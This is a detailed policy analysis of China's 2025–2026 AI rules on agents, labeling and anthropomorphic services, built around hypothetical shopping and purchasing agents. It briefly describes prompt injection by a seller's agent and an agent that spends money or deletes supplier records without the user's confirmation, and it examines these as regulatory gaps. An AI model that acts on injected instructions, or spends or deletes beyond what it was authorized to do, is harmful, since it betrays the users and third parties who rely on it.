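Opponents of a unified law had replied before the guidelines came out. AI Safety in China reports that in April 2026 one state media article said "conditions are not ripe" for unified national legislation, and another called a systematic AI law "not advisable". They argued that the technology changes quickly and a comprehensive statute would be too rigid to keep up. On 7 May, Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) recommended "moving fast in small steps" instead.

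Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, takes a middle position. An extract in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), from an interview with Zhi and Dai Xin of Peking University, supports rules for particular sectors first and a national law later. It argues that uses of AI differ so much that a law covering all of them would be too general, and that court cases and local legislation can show what works in the meantime. The fuller Chinese text, Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), includes Zhi's view that before passing a comprehensive law, lawmakers need to understand how AI develops, how industry uses it, and how the present rules and regulators perform. These conditions are sensible, but they could justify waiting indefinitely because AI will keep developing.

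The objection that a statute would be rigid applies more to a long, detailed law than to the Nanjing draft, which leaves ministries free to revise the specifics. The Zhejiang drafters have tried to address a different concern, compliance costs. Scholars told Caixin (*浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉*, 2026) that the first version responded to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small firms.

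The government has moved towards the supporters of an AI law, at least in its announcements. On 11 May, three days after the guidelines, the State Council promised faster progress on "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI in its published work plan. The legislature's plan, published the same day, was less definite. The bodies concerned were to research and draft, with deliberation to follow as circumstances allowed. TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) reported that an NDRC spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised on 31 July to speed up work on the AI law.

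On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, repeated the promise in more detail. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) quotes Wang as saying that China would accelerate "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation (基础性综合性立法), alongside laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. The phrase could describe either the basic law that the Nanjing scholars propose or the comprehensive law that the two earlier groups propose.

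As of early December 2026, no official draft of an AI law had appeared. The legislature's standing committee met in early November and passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and activities in Antarctica. The only AI measure listed in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) was the ratification of an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua also reported that on 26 November the National Data Administration published a draft on data rules for AI, containing twelve measures, for public comment. That draft is also a set of "opinions". The State Council first announced work on an AI law more than three years ago, so another promise to speed it up is modest evidence that the law is near.

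### Where the readings part

Four questions divide these views of the guidelines:

- Did the older rules already cover agents? If algorithm filing and the Interim Measures reach software that buys tickets, the agencies added less in May than talk of a new branch suggests.
- Do the guidelines bind anyone? A developer needs to know whether to treat them as an order, as advice or as early notice of a law.
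- Who enforces them? Three agencies signed the document, but regulators of particular sectors and the courts may have more to do with an agent that harms someone.
- What has followed since May? Pilots and subsidies, technical standards, and binding limits on what agents may do would each point to a different reading.

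## Whether algorithm filing and the generative AI measures already cover agents

Before May 2026, a Chinese company launching an agent had to consider three departmental rules: the 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms, the deep synthesis provisions and the Interim Measures for generative AI. None of them mentions agents, but they may still cover agents, depending on how each rule defines its scope and on what it requires of the company.

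### Algorithm filing

The 2022 provisions apply to companies that use "algorithmic recommendation technology" to provide internet information services in mainland China. The name suggests video feeds and news apps, but the definition is wider. In Toner, Creemers and Webster's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), Article 2 lists algorithms that do any of the following:

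- generate or synthesise content
- personalise recommendations
- rank and select
- search and filter
- carry out "dispatching and decision-making"

"Dispatching and decision-making" sounds much like the work of an agent, but the same sentence covers these algorithms only when a company uses them "to provide information to users" (向用户提供信息). An agent that shows its user three flights is providing information. Paying for one of them is a different act, and on a narrow reading the provisions don't cover it.

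Article 20, which requires platforms that dispatch work to protect workers' pay and rest, supports a wider reading. When a delivery app assigns an order to a rider, it is formally sending information, but it is also directing the rider's work. If the drafters considered that an information service, they might have considered software that picks and books a flight one too, but the text is compatible with both readings.

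Many of the duties in the provisions apply to every company they cover, but only providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" must file. None of the three rules defines this phrase, but it roughly means services that can influence what many people think or bring them together to act. A news feed clearly qualifies, while a tool that finds train tickets hardly seems to, unless it also carries a forum or recommends articles. Article 23 lists "the degree of interference in users' activities" as one factor in a system for grading providers, which the CAC is to set up with other departments. That factor would suit agents well, but it is not part of the test for filing.

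A company that has to file must do so within ten working days of starting the service. It submits its name, the form of the service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the information it intends to publish, and it must report any change to these details within ten working days. Officials then have 30 working days to respond. If the materials are complete, they grant the filing and issue a number, which the company must display. As written, the rules have officials check only that the paperwork is in order before granting a filing. The same companies must also carry out a separate security assessment, which is a closer examination, and the CAC and other departments can conduct assessments and order corrections.

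A company that fails to file faces a warning or public criticism and an order to correct the violation, unless a statute or administrative regulation provides otherwise. If it refuses, or the case is serious, officials can suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 yuan (about 1,400 US dollars) and 100,000 yuan, the usual maximum for a departmental rule. A company that files false materials can also lose its filing.

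The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), available in translation in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, extended this system to software that uses generative algorithms to create text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Its examples include question-and-answer dialogue, so it covers the conversational part of an agent. Providers must verify their users' real identities, label certain content, and review both what users enter and what the software produces. Companies that supply the underlying technology must also file. A new function requires a security assessment if it has public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities. App stores must check that services have completed their assessments and filings, and act against those that break the rules, for example by refusing to list them.

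### The Interim Measures

Seven bodies issued the Interim Measures, including all three that later signed the guidelines on agents. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023) apply to services that use generative AI to produce text, images, audio, video "or other content" for the public in mainland China. An agent built on a language model generates text whenever it replies to its user or writes a call to a tool, so a publicly available agent of this kind almost always falls within the definition.

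The Interim Measures apply only to generative AI offered to the public in mainland China, so they exclude companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use it without offering it to the mainland public. Article 22 expressly counts companies as providers if they sell access to a model through a programming interface (API) that other firms' software can call, so the measures cover them.

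Providers must use training data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for any personal information in the data. They must also take effective steps to make the data more accurate and diverse. Once the service is running, they must promptly stop and remove any unlawful content they discover, correct the model through further training, and report the matter to the authorities. Prohibited content includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system, obscenity and false information.

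Two further duties apply to agents, perhaps more directly than the drafters foresaw. A provider that finds a user doing something illegal with its service must act, for example by warning the user, restricting functions or suspending the service, and must keep records and report the case. This would apply to someone who tells an agent to run an online fraud. Providers also must not collect unnecessary personal information. An agent that reads a year of calendar entries to book one train could well break this rule.

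The Interim Measures set no fines of their own. Article 21 refers to the penalties in other laws, such as those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can warn or publicly criticise a provider and order it to correct the fault. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

### Filing before launch

Article 17 requires services with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities to undergo a security assessment and to complete algorithm filing under the 2022 provisions. Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023) called these the core regulatory requirements for generative products.

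Article 17 sets no deadline, and the 2022 provisions allow ten days after launch. Legal 500 nevertheless describes the filing, and the assessment where one applies, as steps to complete before launch. Practice seems to have become stricter than the text. App stores are probably part of the reason, since a company cannot make much use of the ten days if a store will not list its app without a filing. Han Kun reported that on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. The operator told developers that their apps lacked the licences needed to operate in China, and pointed them to the deep synthesis provisions.

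In practice there are also two kinds of filing, which Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Fangda Partners, call "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*. They divide a product into its components. If it contains a generative model, a search algorithm and a ranking algorithm, the company submits the search and ranking algorithms to the central CAC for algorithm filing. It submits a separate generative AI filing for the generative component to the provincial office.

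If an app directly calls another company's model that has already completed filing (备案), the local cyberspace office registers the app (登记), with no new national filing, so a small firm does not have to account for a model it did not train. In its November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the CAC also told companies with generative products already online to display the name of the model and its filing or registration number, either prominently or on the product's details page.

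By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications or functions had completed registration. At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Registrations more than doubled in those ten months, while filings grew by two thirds. In September and October, local offices registered 224 products and the CAC completed 133 filings. A growing share of the generative AI products reaching the Chinese public seems to be software that one company has built on another company's model, and many agents are built this way.

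The totals do not show how many of these products are agents. In its notice, the CAC picked out three services that run on phones and one that offers human-like interaction, which the Anthropomorphic Measures regulate, but it gave no separate figure for agents.

### A public shopping assistant

Shopping by agent is already common in China. In February 2026 a promotion let Qwen users order milk tea by asking the agent, and it was so popular that the servers crashed at one point, according to 环球时报's *“端侧智能体”将走向何方* (2026). Suppose a small company in Hangzhou builds a shopping assistant on a model that another firm has already filed. A user asks for a rice cooker under 300 yuan (about 42 US dollars), and the assistant searches several shops, recommends a cooker, orders it and pays.

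The model's developer sells access through an API, so it is a provider under the Interim Measures and is responsible for the training data. The Hangzhou company must use a model from a lawful source. If it trains the model further on its customers' conversations, it takes on the training data duties too.

The assistant calls a filed model, so the company would register it with the local office. It may not have to register, because Article 17 applies only to services with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities, and advice on rice cookers has little of either. But the CAC's notice describes local registration for products that call filed models without repeating that condition in the same sentence. Because the test is undefined and an app store expects a registration number, a cautious company would register.

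Then the assistant chooses what to show. Han Kun notes that the 2022 provisions cover recommendations in online shopping. If the company has written its own ranking algorithm, it would file that algorithm separately under Yin and colleagues' method. If the language model reads the shops' pages and picks a cooker, it is hard to say whether there is a ranking algorithm to file, although the user gets much the same service. In either case, a company covered by the provisions must let users turn off personalised recommendations. It also may not use their shopping habits to charge unreasonably different prices, or design its algorithms to encourage excessive spending.

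The content rules apply to the conversation, so the company must deal with unlawful text, keep what the user types confidential and offer a way to complain. The duty to improve the accuracy and reliability of generated content is relevant if the assistant invents a safety certificate for the cooker.

Finally, the assistant pays the 300 yuan. By then the company has completed a registration and perhaps a filing, but none of the three rules has required it to ask the user before spending the money.

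### A company's purchasing agent

Suppose a factory in Suzhou uses an agent to buy packaging. The agent checks the stock, requests quotes from suppliers, places orders of up to 50,000 yuan (about 7,000 US dollars) without human approval, and deletes supplier records it classifies as outdated from the company's database. It calls the same filed model as the shopping assistant.

The Interim Measures do not apply to the factory, because only its own staff use the agent. The factory does not have to register the agent or display a model number. If the model's developer offers the model to the public, it still has duties of its own, but these concern the model and the developer's service. The developer may know nothing about the factory's purchasing limits.

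The algorithm provisions probably do not apply either. The agent makes decisions, so it resembles one of the listed types, but the factory isn't providing an internet information service to anyone. Even if it were, a program that orders cardboard boxes would be unlikely to influence public opinion. The deep synthesis provisions also cover internet information services, so they probably do not apply for the same reason.

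The suppliers make the case slightly less clear, because they are outsiders who receive text the agent has written. But the Interim Measures define a "user" as someone who uses the service to generate content, and a supplier reading an emailed request for a quote is not doing that. The exclusion would be much harder to rely on if the factory opened a website where any business could question the agent about upcoming orders.

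So the factory's agent, which can commit 50,000 yuan, has fewer AI-specific duties than the one that buys a rice cooker. This is because the drafters were worried about what the public reads, and the factory's agent publishes nothing. The factory can also decide how much of its money to put at risk. These reasons are weaker when a mistake harms someone outside the company, such as a small supplier that loses its main customer because an agent deleted its record.

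### Payments, deletions and messages

The filing rules are least detailed about the actions either agent can take. Article 24's list of items for algorithm filing does not include the tools an agent can call, the money it can spend or the files it can delete. The list is open-ended, and a company could describe these in its self-assessment, but the provisions do not require it to.

Yin and colleagues describe more fully what companies disclose in practice, including risk management, record keeping, human oversight, and assessments of robustness and cybersecurity. An official who read a complete set of these documents might well learn that a person has to confirm large payments, so the CAC may know something about how agents behave. But the official would be reading the developer's description of a design, and none of the three rules specifies when a person must confirm a payment, so the official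 would have no standard for judging that part of the design.

Article 17 of the 2022 provisions comes closest to covering agents. If a company uses an algorithm in a way that has a major influence on users' rights and interests, it must give an explanation and bear liability according to law. A user whose assistant had emptied a bank account could reasonably invoke this, provided the assistant counts as a recommendation service. But the article would help only after the money was gone, and a smaller error, such as ordering two rice cookers instead of one, may not count as "major".

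Deletions of lawful material that a user wants to keep receive even less attention. The many deletion requirements in the three rules concern unlawful content that the provider ought to remove. An assistant told to clear out promotional emails might also delete the warranty for a cooker. The general duty to provide a "safe, stable" service might cover a fault that did this to thousands of people, but it is too vague for a developer to work out which deletions need permission.

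The existing rules partly cover messages between agents. If the shopping assistant haggles with a seller's agent, each message it sends is generated text, and the provider has to act if it discovers unlawful content in one. That duty wouldn't apply to a lawful offer to buy twenty cookers, even if the user wanted only one. For incoming messages, the deep synthesis provisions leave a gap because they require a review only of what users enter and what the software generates. A hidden instruction from the seller's agent, a form of prompt injection, comes from a third party, so a company could follow the wording exactly and never check for it.

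Agents also change after launch. The Hangzhou company might start with an assistant that only recommends products and add payment three months later. It would have to report the addition under the 2022 provisions if this changed the filed details, such as the form of the service. The deep synthesis provisions require a fresh security assessment for a new function only if it has public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities, and payment has neither. A feature that let users post the assistant's product reviews would be more likely to need an assessment, although it could cause users far less financial harm.

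One other early rule, the trial measures on AI ethics review, does address autonomy directly. The measures have been in force since March 2026 and apply to companies, universities, research institutes and medical institutions. They require outside experts to review highly autonomous decision-making systems in settings where safety or health is at risk. The system doesn't have to be offered to the public, so the measures could cover an internal agent, such as one a hospital developed to adjust patients' treatment. Han Kun adds that an activity already filed or registered under the algorithm, deep synthesis or generative AI rules does not need the expert review if that process included an ethics review.

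### Covered products and uncovered acts

Yin and colleagues do not discuss agents by name, but their method of dividing a product into components provides the best argument that the older rules already cover agents. Under this method, an agent is a generative model with some search and ranking algorithms attached, and each component has its own filing. Others also treat agents as a kind of generative AI. For example, XJTLU's *The "Hidden Reefs" of Data Compliance* (2026), an article on the duties of generative AI providers, mentions the agent OpenClaw in its opening paragraphs. A practical advantage of this approach is that a company cannot escape the content rules by calling its chatbot an agent.

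Its weakness is that an agent's danger often comes from how its components work together. An agent can buy the wrong thing when its language model misreads a request and its payment tool correctly carries out the mistaken order. Separate reviews of the two might find nothing wrong with the payment tool and only an ordinary error rate in the model.

The Legal 500 article considers the same components but reaches the opposite conclusion. It places an agent's synthetic voices and images under the deep synthesis provisions, its personalised decisions under the algorithm provisions and its generated content under the Interim Measures. It calls this fragmented approach "ill-equipped" for the risks peculiar to agents, such as users losing control and uncertainty over who is liable. Zhao also says that stolen credentials, leaks of company data and prompt injection are problems that go well beyond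 content moderation.

The two examples support the lawyers who find gaps, although the gaps are narrower than Geopolitechs' description of a new branch of regulation suggests. A public agent built on a language model is already a regulated product, and its developer has to consider data, content, privacy and probably registration. The older AI rules leave almost untouched the decision to spend, delete or commit the user to something, which item 6 of the guidelines addresses. If the three agencies had thought that agents needed only a small correction, they could have proposed amending the Interim Measures, which they had all helped to issue. Their choice of a separate document is modest evidence that they saw agents as a different problem, though a set of opinions is also quicker to write than an amendment.

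Other laws may still cover agents that fall outside the AI rules. The buyer of an unwanted rice cooker can rely on contract and consumer law, and the Suzhou factory is subject to the statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information like any other company. These laws can settle many disputes after the fact. They are less useful to an official who wants to know in advance which agents, particularly those inside companies, can spend money. Many of the agents that officials are encouraging under AI Plus may therefore never appear in the CAC's totals.

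## Whether the labeling rules cover what an agent does

The Labeling Measures, the last of the four earlier AI texts, apply to companies that fall under any of the other three, which are the rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI (Article 2). The Measures therefore cover the Hangzhou shopping assistant but probably not the Suzhou factory's purchasing agent. The CAC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the National Radio and Television Administration issued the Measures in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September that year.

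The Measures are a "normative document" (规范性文件), not a departmental rule, despite their title. The CAC describes them this way in a Q&A published with the text, and the four bodies issued them by notice. A document of this kind cannot create penalties, so Article 13 leaves breaches to other laws, regulations and rules. The labeling duties have firmer support in the deep synthesis provisions, which already required both visible and embedded labels, and in a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, which sets out how to make them.

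### Visible labels

A visible label is one that people can readily see or hear. Article 4 requires it for services that might confuse or mislead the public. An annex to the standard gives examples, including chatbots and writing tools that imitate a person, cloned voices, face swaps, and image and video generators. The standard then sets requirements for each type of content:

| Content | Form of the label | Position, size and duration |
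|---|---|---|
| Text | Words combining "AI" with "generated" or "synthesised", or a small corner mark containing "AI" | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle |
| Image | The same kind of wording | Edge or corner; characters at least 5% of the shortest side in height |
| Audio | A spoken notice at normal speed, or the rhythm short-long, short-short (Morse code for "AI") | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle |
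| Video | The same kind of wording | Edge or corner of the opening picture, for at least two seconds; characters at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Virtual scene | The same kind of wording | Edge or corner of the opening view; characters at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Chat window or similar interface | The same kind of wording | On display continuously, near the content or elsewhere in the window |

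On a picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, for example, the characters have to be at least 54 pixels high.

The last row matters most for agents. A company whose service writes text can put the label either in the text or in the window around it, so it can comply by showing a permanent "AI-generated" line at the bottom of a chatbot's screen, without labeling the replies themselves. If users can download, copy or export the content, the company must make sure the file itself contains a visible label.

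As an exception, the company may supply an unlabeled version to a user who asks for one if its user agreement makes the user responsible for labeling and the company keeps logs, including who received the content, for at least six months.

### Labels inside the file

Embedded labels are harder to notice because they sit in a file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with a photo or video. The standard requires a metadata field with "AIGC" (AI-generated content) in its name, which holds seven entries:

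- `Label`: 1 for confirmed AI content, 2 for possible and 3 for suspected
- `ContentProducer`: the name or code of the company whose service generated the content
- `ProduceID`: that company's unique number for the item
- `ContentPropagator`: the name or code of the platform that distributes it
- `PropagateID`: the platform's unique number for the item
- `ReservedCode1` and `ReservedCode2`: space for optional security data, such as a digital signature that helps reveal tampering

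On 28 August 2025, TC260 added a practice guide for image files, including JPEG, PNG and GIF, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* (2025).

The Measures encourage but do not require digital watermarks, which are signals hidden in the content itself. The CAC also chose not to require embedded labels in text, explaining that both techniques were still difficult or could raise companies' costs. This leaves a large gap for agents built on language models, since they mostly produce text.

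### Checks by platforms and app stores

When someone posts a file, the platform has to check its metadata. If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform must display a notice confirming that it is. If there is no embedded label but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is no declaration either, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected to be AI-generated. In all three cases, the platform adds its own details to the metadata.

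Users who publish AI-generated content on such a platform must declare it and use the platform's labeling function. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply others with tools for doing so.

App stores have to ask developers whether an app generates content and, if it does, check their labeling materials. According to a July 2026 CAC notice, Huawei's store had added a special review of generative AI filings and labels.

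### A review, an email and an invoice

The buyer of the rice cooker in Hangzhou might also ask the assistant to post a review of the cooker, email the landlord about a faulty kitchen socket, and pay the electrician's 400-yuan invoice (about 56 US dollars).

The labeling rules apply most clearly to the review. The assistant writes it in the voice of a satisfied customer, which might mislead the public about who wrote it. But the "AI-generated" line in the assistant's window does not appear with the review on the shop's website. Posting might count as a form of export, since Article 4's list of such functions is open-ended. However, the article requires a label in the exported file, and a review entered in a web form is not a file. A cautious developer would add the label to the review itself.

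The user also has a duty to declare the review as AI-generated, but may never see the form where the shop asks for this. The assistant could tick the box declaring AI-generated content, although the Measures do not mention software that publishes on a person's behalf. If it leaves the box empty, the user may be in breach without knowing the box existed. The shop then has no metadata and no declaration, and must look for traces of AI in a short review of a rice cooker. A generated photo would be easier to handle, because the shop could use its embedded label to mark it as AI-generated.

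Even a correct label does not show whether the user asked for the review or read it before it went online. If the assistant gives the cooker five stars and writes nothing, there is no text to label, though the rating could affect sales just as much.

The email is less clearly covered. It goes to one landlord, who is hardly "the public", and sending a private message is probably not publishing on a content platform. The company could also argue that a notice in the assistant's window is enough, although only the tenant sees that window. So the landlord may well receive an unlabeled email that appears to come from the tenant personally. If the email offers to pay for rewiring the kitchen, the important question is whether the tenant authorized that offer, which a label would not show.

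To pay the electrician's 400-yuan invoice, the assistant sends the payment service an amount and an account number. The language model generated this instruction, so on a very literal reading it is AI-generated text. But visible labels are meant for people, and a program receives this instruction. Neither the Measures nor the standard requires the payment record to show that an agent started the transaction, so to the electrician it can look like a payment the tenant made personally.

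Labels might still help the assistant recognise a fake invoice. If a fraudster made one with a Chinese image generator, the file should contain the AIGC field, which the assistant could check before paying. But the Measures do not require this check, and the fraudster would probably remove the label. The field would not prove fraud either, since an honest electrician might also use AI to make invoices.

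The labeling duties therefore apply most strongly to the review and hardly at all to the payment, the only one of the three tasks that directly spends the user's money.

### Labels compared with behavior records

An embedded label identifies a piece of content and the company behind it, but not the assistant or the task. Thousands of customers' assistants would share the same `ContentProducer` entry, and the `ProduceID` number belongs to the photo. The guidelines propose to address this gap with traceable records of agents' behavior and digital identities that belong to the agents themselves.

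A behavior record would cover the steps the agent took. For the invoice, a useful record would show which file the assistant opened, which payee it found, what the user had authorized and when the money left the account. Without these details, nobody could work out why the assistant paid the wrong person.

Some actions would need a record but no label. If the tenant writes the email and the assistant sends it to the wrong landlord, no AI-generated content is involved. A picture that a user gets from a chatbot and posts by hand needs a label, even though no agent has acted.

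The six-month log for unlabeled content is the closest thing in the Measures to a record of behavior. It shows who received the content but doesn't have to show what that person or an agent did with it next. An investigator who found a labeled photo could use the photo's number to ask the company about the session that produced it. Other rules or the company's own practice would determine whether it still had a record of payments from that session.

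### Sanctions for missing labels

The CAC began enforcing the Measures within three months. On 25 November 2025 it announced warnings, correction orders and app store removals for mobile apps that had not complied, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* (2025).

On 12 February 2026 the agency published cases involving people who post AI content. Platforms and regulators had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026). These figures cover invented stories and impersonation of public figures as well as missing labels.

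The best-known case followed on 28 April and involved three ByteDance products: Jianying (CapCut abroad), a video editor; Maoxiang (Catbox), which lets users create AI characters and talk to them; and Jimeng AI (Dreamina), which generates images and video. In its notice, translated in GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026), the CAC found that the products had not effectively carried out the labeling requirements. It cited the Cybersecurity Law and the Interim Measures as well as the Labeling Measures.

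Local regulators summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and imposed "strict penalties" on the staff responsible, as Jiang (2026) reported in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*. Reuters noted that the notice gave no details of those penalties. The announced measures did not include fining the company or ordering any of the products offline.

A smaller company in Sichuan fared worse, as regulators ordered it to take its mini-program offline, according to a CAC notice of 15 September 2026. The mini-program, a small app that runs inside WeChat, offered AI chat and image generation. It had no visible or embedded labels, and exported content had no visible labels either. The company had also not carried out a required security assessment.

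*Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) treats this as evidence that poor labeling can lead directly to a product's removal. That may be so, but the missing assessment makes it hard to know whether the labeling faults would have led to removal on their own. The case is better evidence of what inspectors check. They examined the metadata and exported content as well as what appeared on screen, so a developer cannot rely on a visible label in the chat window alone.

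None of these cases concerned a purchase, a payment or a deletion by an agent. During the wider campaign against AI misuse that began in April, the CAC did act against websites and platforms that hosted agents, but again over content. The agents' cover images, descriptions or conversations contained sexual or other material harmful to minors, as Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported.

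The case closest to the rice cooker review appears in the CAC's notice of 2 September. Several social media accounts had promoted AI "hosting" software that imitates a real person running an account and replying to comments. The CAC classed this as "water army" activity, the Chinese term for organised posting that passes for genuine public opinion, rather than a labeling breach. The notice reported action against the accounts that advertised the software, but none against its developers.

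## Whether the guidelines are legally binding

The guidelines do not bind developers by themselves, because most of what the agencies ask for in them, including the division of decisions between user and agent, is not backed by other laws or departmental rules. The Labeling Measures had such backing, so the CAC could punish companies for missing labels. Some commentators have given the guidelines an enforcement date that belongs to a different text.

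### A binding rule from four weeks earlier

On 10 April 2026 the three agencies behind the guidelines, together with the Ministry of Public Security and the State Administration for Market Regulation, issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services (the Anthropomorphic Measures). These measures deal with AI companions and similar products. The law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), identifies this departmental rule as the five agencies' Order No. 21.

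| | The guidelines | The Anthropomorphic Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Implementation Opinions" | "Interim Measures" |
| Stated basis | The State Council's AI Plus opinions | Statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and a regulation protecting minors online |
| Form | 38 numbered items | Numbered articles |
| Date of issue | 8 May 2026 | 10 April 2026 |
| Effective date | None | 15 July 2026 |
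| Duties | Mainly tasks for officials | Duties for providers of a defined service |
| User threshold | None | In the December 2025 draft, 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users |
| Penalties | None | A rule of this rank can set warnings, public criticism and limited fines; statutes can add heavier ones |

The stated basis matters because a departmental rule must implement a higher-ranking text. The Anthropomorphic Measures cite three statutes and a State Council regulation in Article 1. In the opening of the guidelines, as Sinocism prints them in Chinese, the agencies cite no statute and write that they drew up "these implementation opinions" (本实施意见) to carry out the AI Plus opinions, which are themselves a policy document.

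Geopolitechs' full translation contains no effective date and no penalty clause. In the CAC's published answers to reporters, the agency's official mentioned neither a starting date nor sanctions when asked what would happen next. The official also described the work on permissions and behavioral controls as guidance for companies developing agents.

The two texts overlap on one risk, emotional dependence, but handle it differently. In item 5 of the guidelines, the agencies want to "guard against" addiction and dependence among minors and the elderly, but don't say who should do so or how. The Anthropomorphic Measures put duties on the provider that are specific enough for a developer to check a product against. According to AI Safety in China, a provider must offer modes for different age groups, obtain a parent's consent for users under 14, and never supply minors with a virtual partner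 or family member. If a user talks about suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

The threshold comes from the draft. According to Webull, an investors' news feed, the draft required a provider above either figure to carry out a security assessment and send a report to the provincial cyberspace office. Smaller providers would have had the same duty when they launched a service or added functions to it. AI Safety in China does not list a change to the threshold among the main changes in the final version, which is weak evidence that the final version kept it.

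A text can be legally binding and still have an encouraging tone. The Anthropomorphic Measures are binding, yet their drafters renamed the second chapter "service promotion and regulation" and encouraged uses such as childcare and care of the elderly. Binding rules can also be imprecise. Dong and Wang, in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), call the Measures China's first dedicated rule on such services, but argue that the definitions need work and that it is unclear which companies the rule covers. They want separate duties for direct and indirect providers.

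The guidelines are a policy document, so they cannot create penalties, even though one could argue that item 6 is more than advice because its wording on the user's authorization is as firm as that of many rules. Officials who wanted to fine a developer whose agent had exceeded its authorization would have to show that the developer had breached some other law.

### The 15 July date and the three levels

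In an AI-assisted note published in August 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, wrongly states that the guidelines became enforceable on 15 July 2026. It also wrongly states that they prescribe three numbered levels of decision, with automation prohibited at the top level.

The 15 July date belongs to the Anthropomorphic Measures. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* and City-Yuwa's translation all give that date for the rule.

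The levels seem to distort item 6, which sets out three classes of decision but does not number them. An agent cannot lawfully be given a decision that only the user may make, so "automation prohibited" would be a fair description of that class if the agencies had assigned any decisions to it. Item 11's separate scheme, which sets stricter supervision for sensitive sectors, may have added to the confusion.

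The two texts are easy to confuse. The same three agencies signed them four weeks apart, both mention emotional dependence, and news reports discussed them together. For example, *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, covered the rule about to take effect on 15 July and then the May guidelines, without giving an effective date for the guidelines. A hurried reader, or a language model summarising the article, could mistakenly apply the July date to the guidelines.

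The agencies have yet to define the boundary of decision authority between agents and users. Ma and Zhang also quote a milder overstatement by Pan Helin, a member of an MIIT expert committee, who told them that the guidelines clearly define this boundary.

A company that relied on the Cloud Security Alliance's note might waste some effort sorting its product into levels that do not exist. The maker of a companion app could make a more serious mistake by concluding that the July deadline applied only to software that carries out tasks, and so missing the rule that applied to its own product.

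### What Doubao and Qwen withdrew

Before the Anthropomorphic Measures took effect, two chatbot apps announced that they would withdraw agent features. On 3 July 2026, ByteDance's Doubao told users that its agent feature would go offline on 15 July. Chen (2026) reports in *Are we human?* that Alibaba's Qwen followed the next morning, saying it would disable "humanlike interactive agents and user-created agent functions" on 10 July and its broader agent functions and services on 15 July. Doubao users had until 15 October to view and export their conversations before ByteDance deleted them.

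Both apps called these products agents, but many of them were closer to characters. Users could turn the general chatbot into a tutor, a role-playing partner or a companion by giving it a name, a personality, skills and a way of speaking. None of that requires access to a calendar or a payment account. A character that only talks falls outside the guidelines' definition of an agent, though it may well offer the continuous emotional interaction that the Anthropomorphic Measures regulate.

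Doubao gave "product function adjustments" as its reason, which fits almost any motive. Liu Dingding, an internet commentator whom Ma and Zhang interviewed, suggested several possible motives: compliance, preventing third parties from misusing the agents, and cutting investment in a business with limited commercial prospects.

The timing suggests that the two competitors shut down their products to comply with the rule, rather than because each had independently lost interest. Both scheduled their final shutdowns for the day the rule took effect. Qwen's notice also used the phrase "humanlike interactive", which is very close to the title of the rule.

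But the platforms did not have to withdraw everything to comply. The rule excludes customer service, general question-and-answer tools, workplace assistants, and education and research tools, provided they do not involve sustained emotional interaction. A user's custom spreadsheet helper could presumably have stayed. According to a Yicai headline, users complained that the platforms had acted indiscriminately (一刀切, "one cut for all") and suggested paid options and identity checks instead.

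To keep the feature, each company would have had to sort a large and changing collection of user-made characters, work out which ones offered emotional interaction, and identify the minors among its users. The expense of doing this might be worthwhile for a profitable product. According to the commercial explanation, this feature earned too little to justify it, so withdrawal was cheaper.

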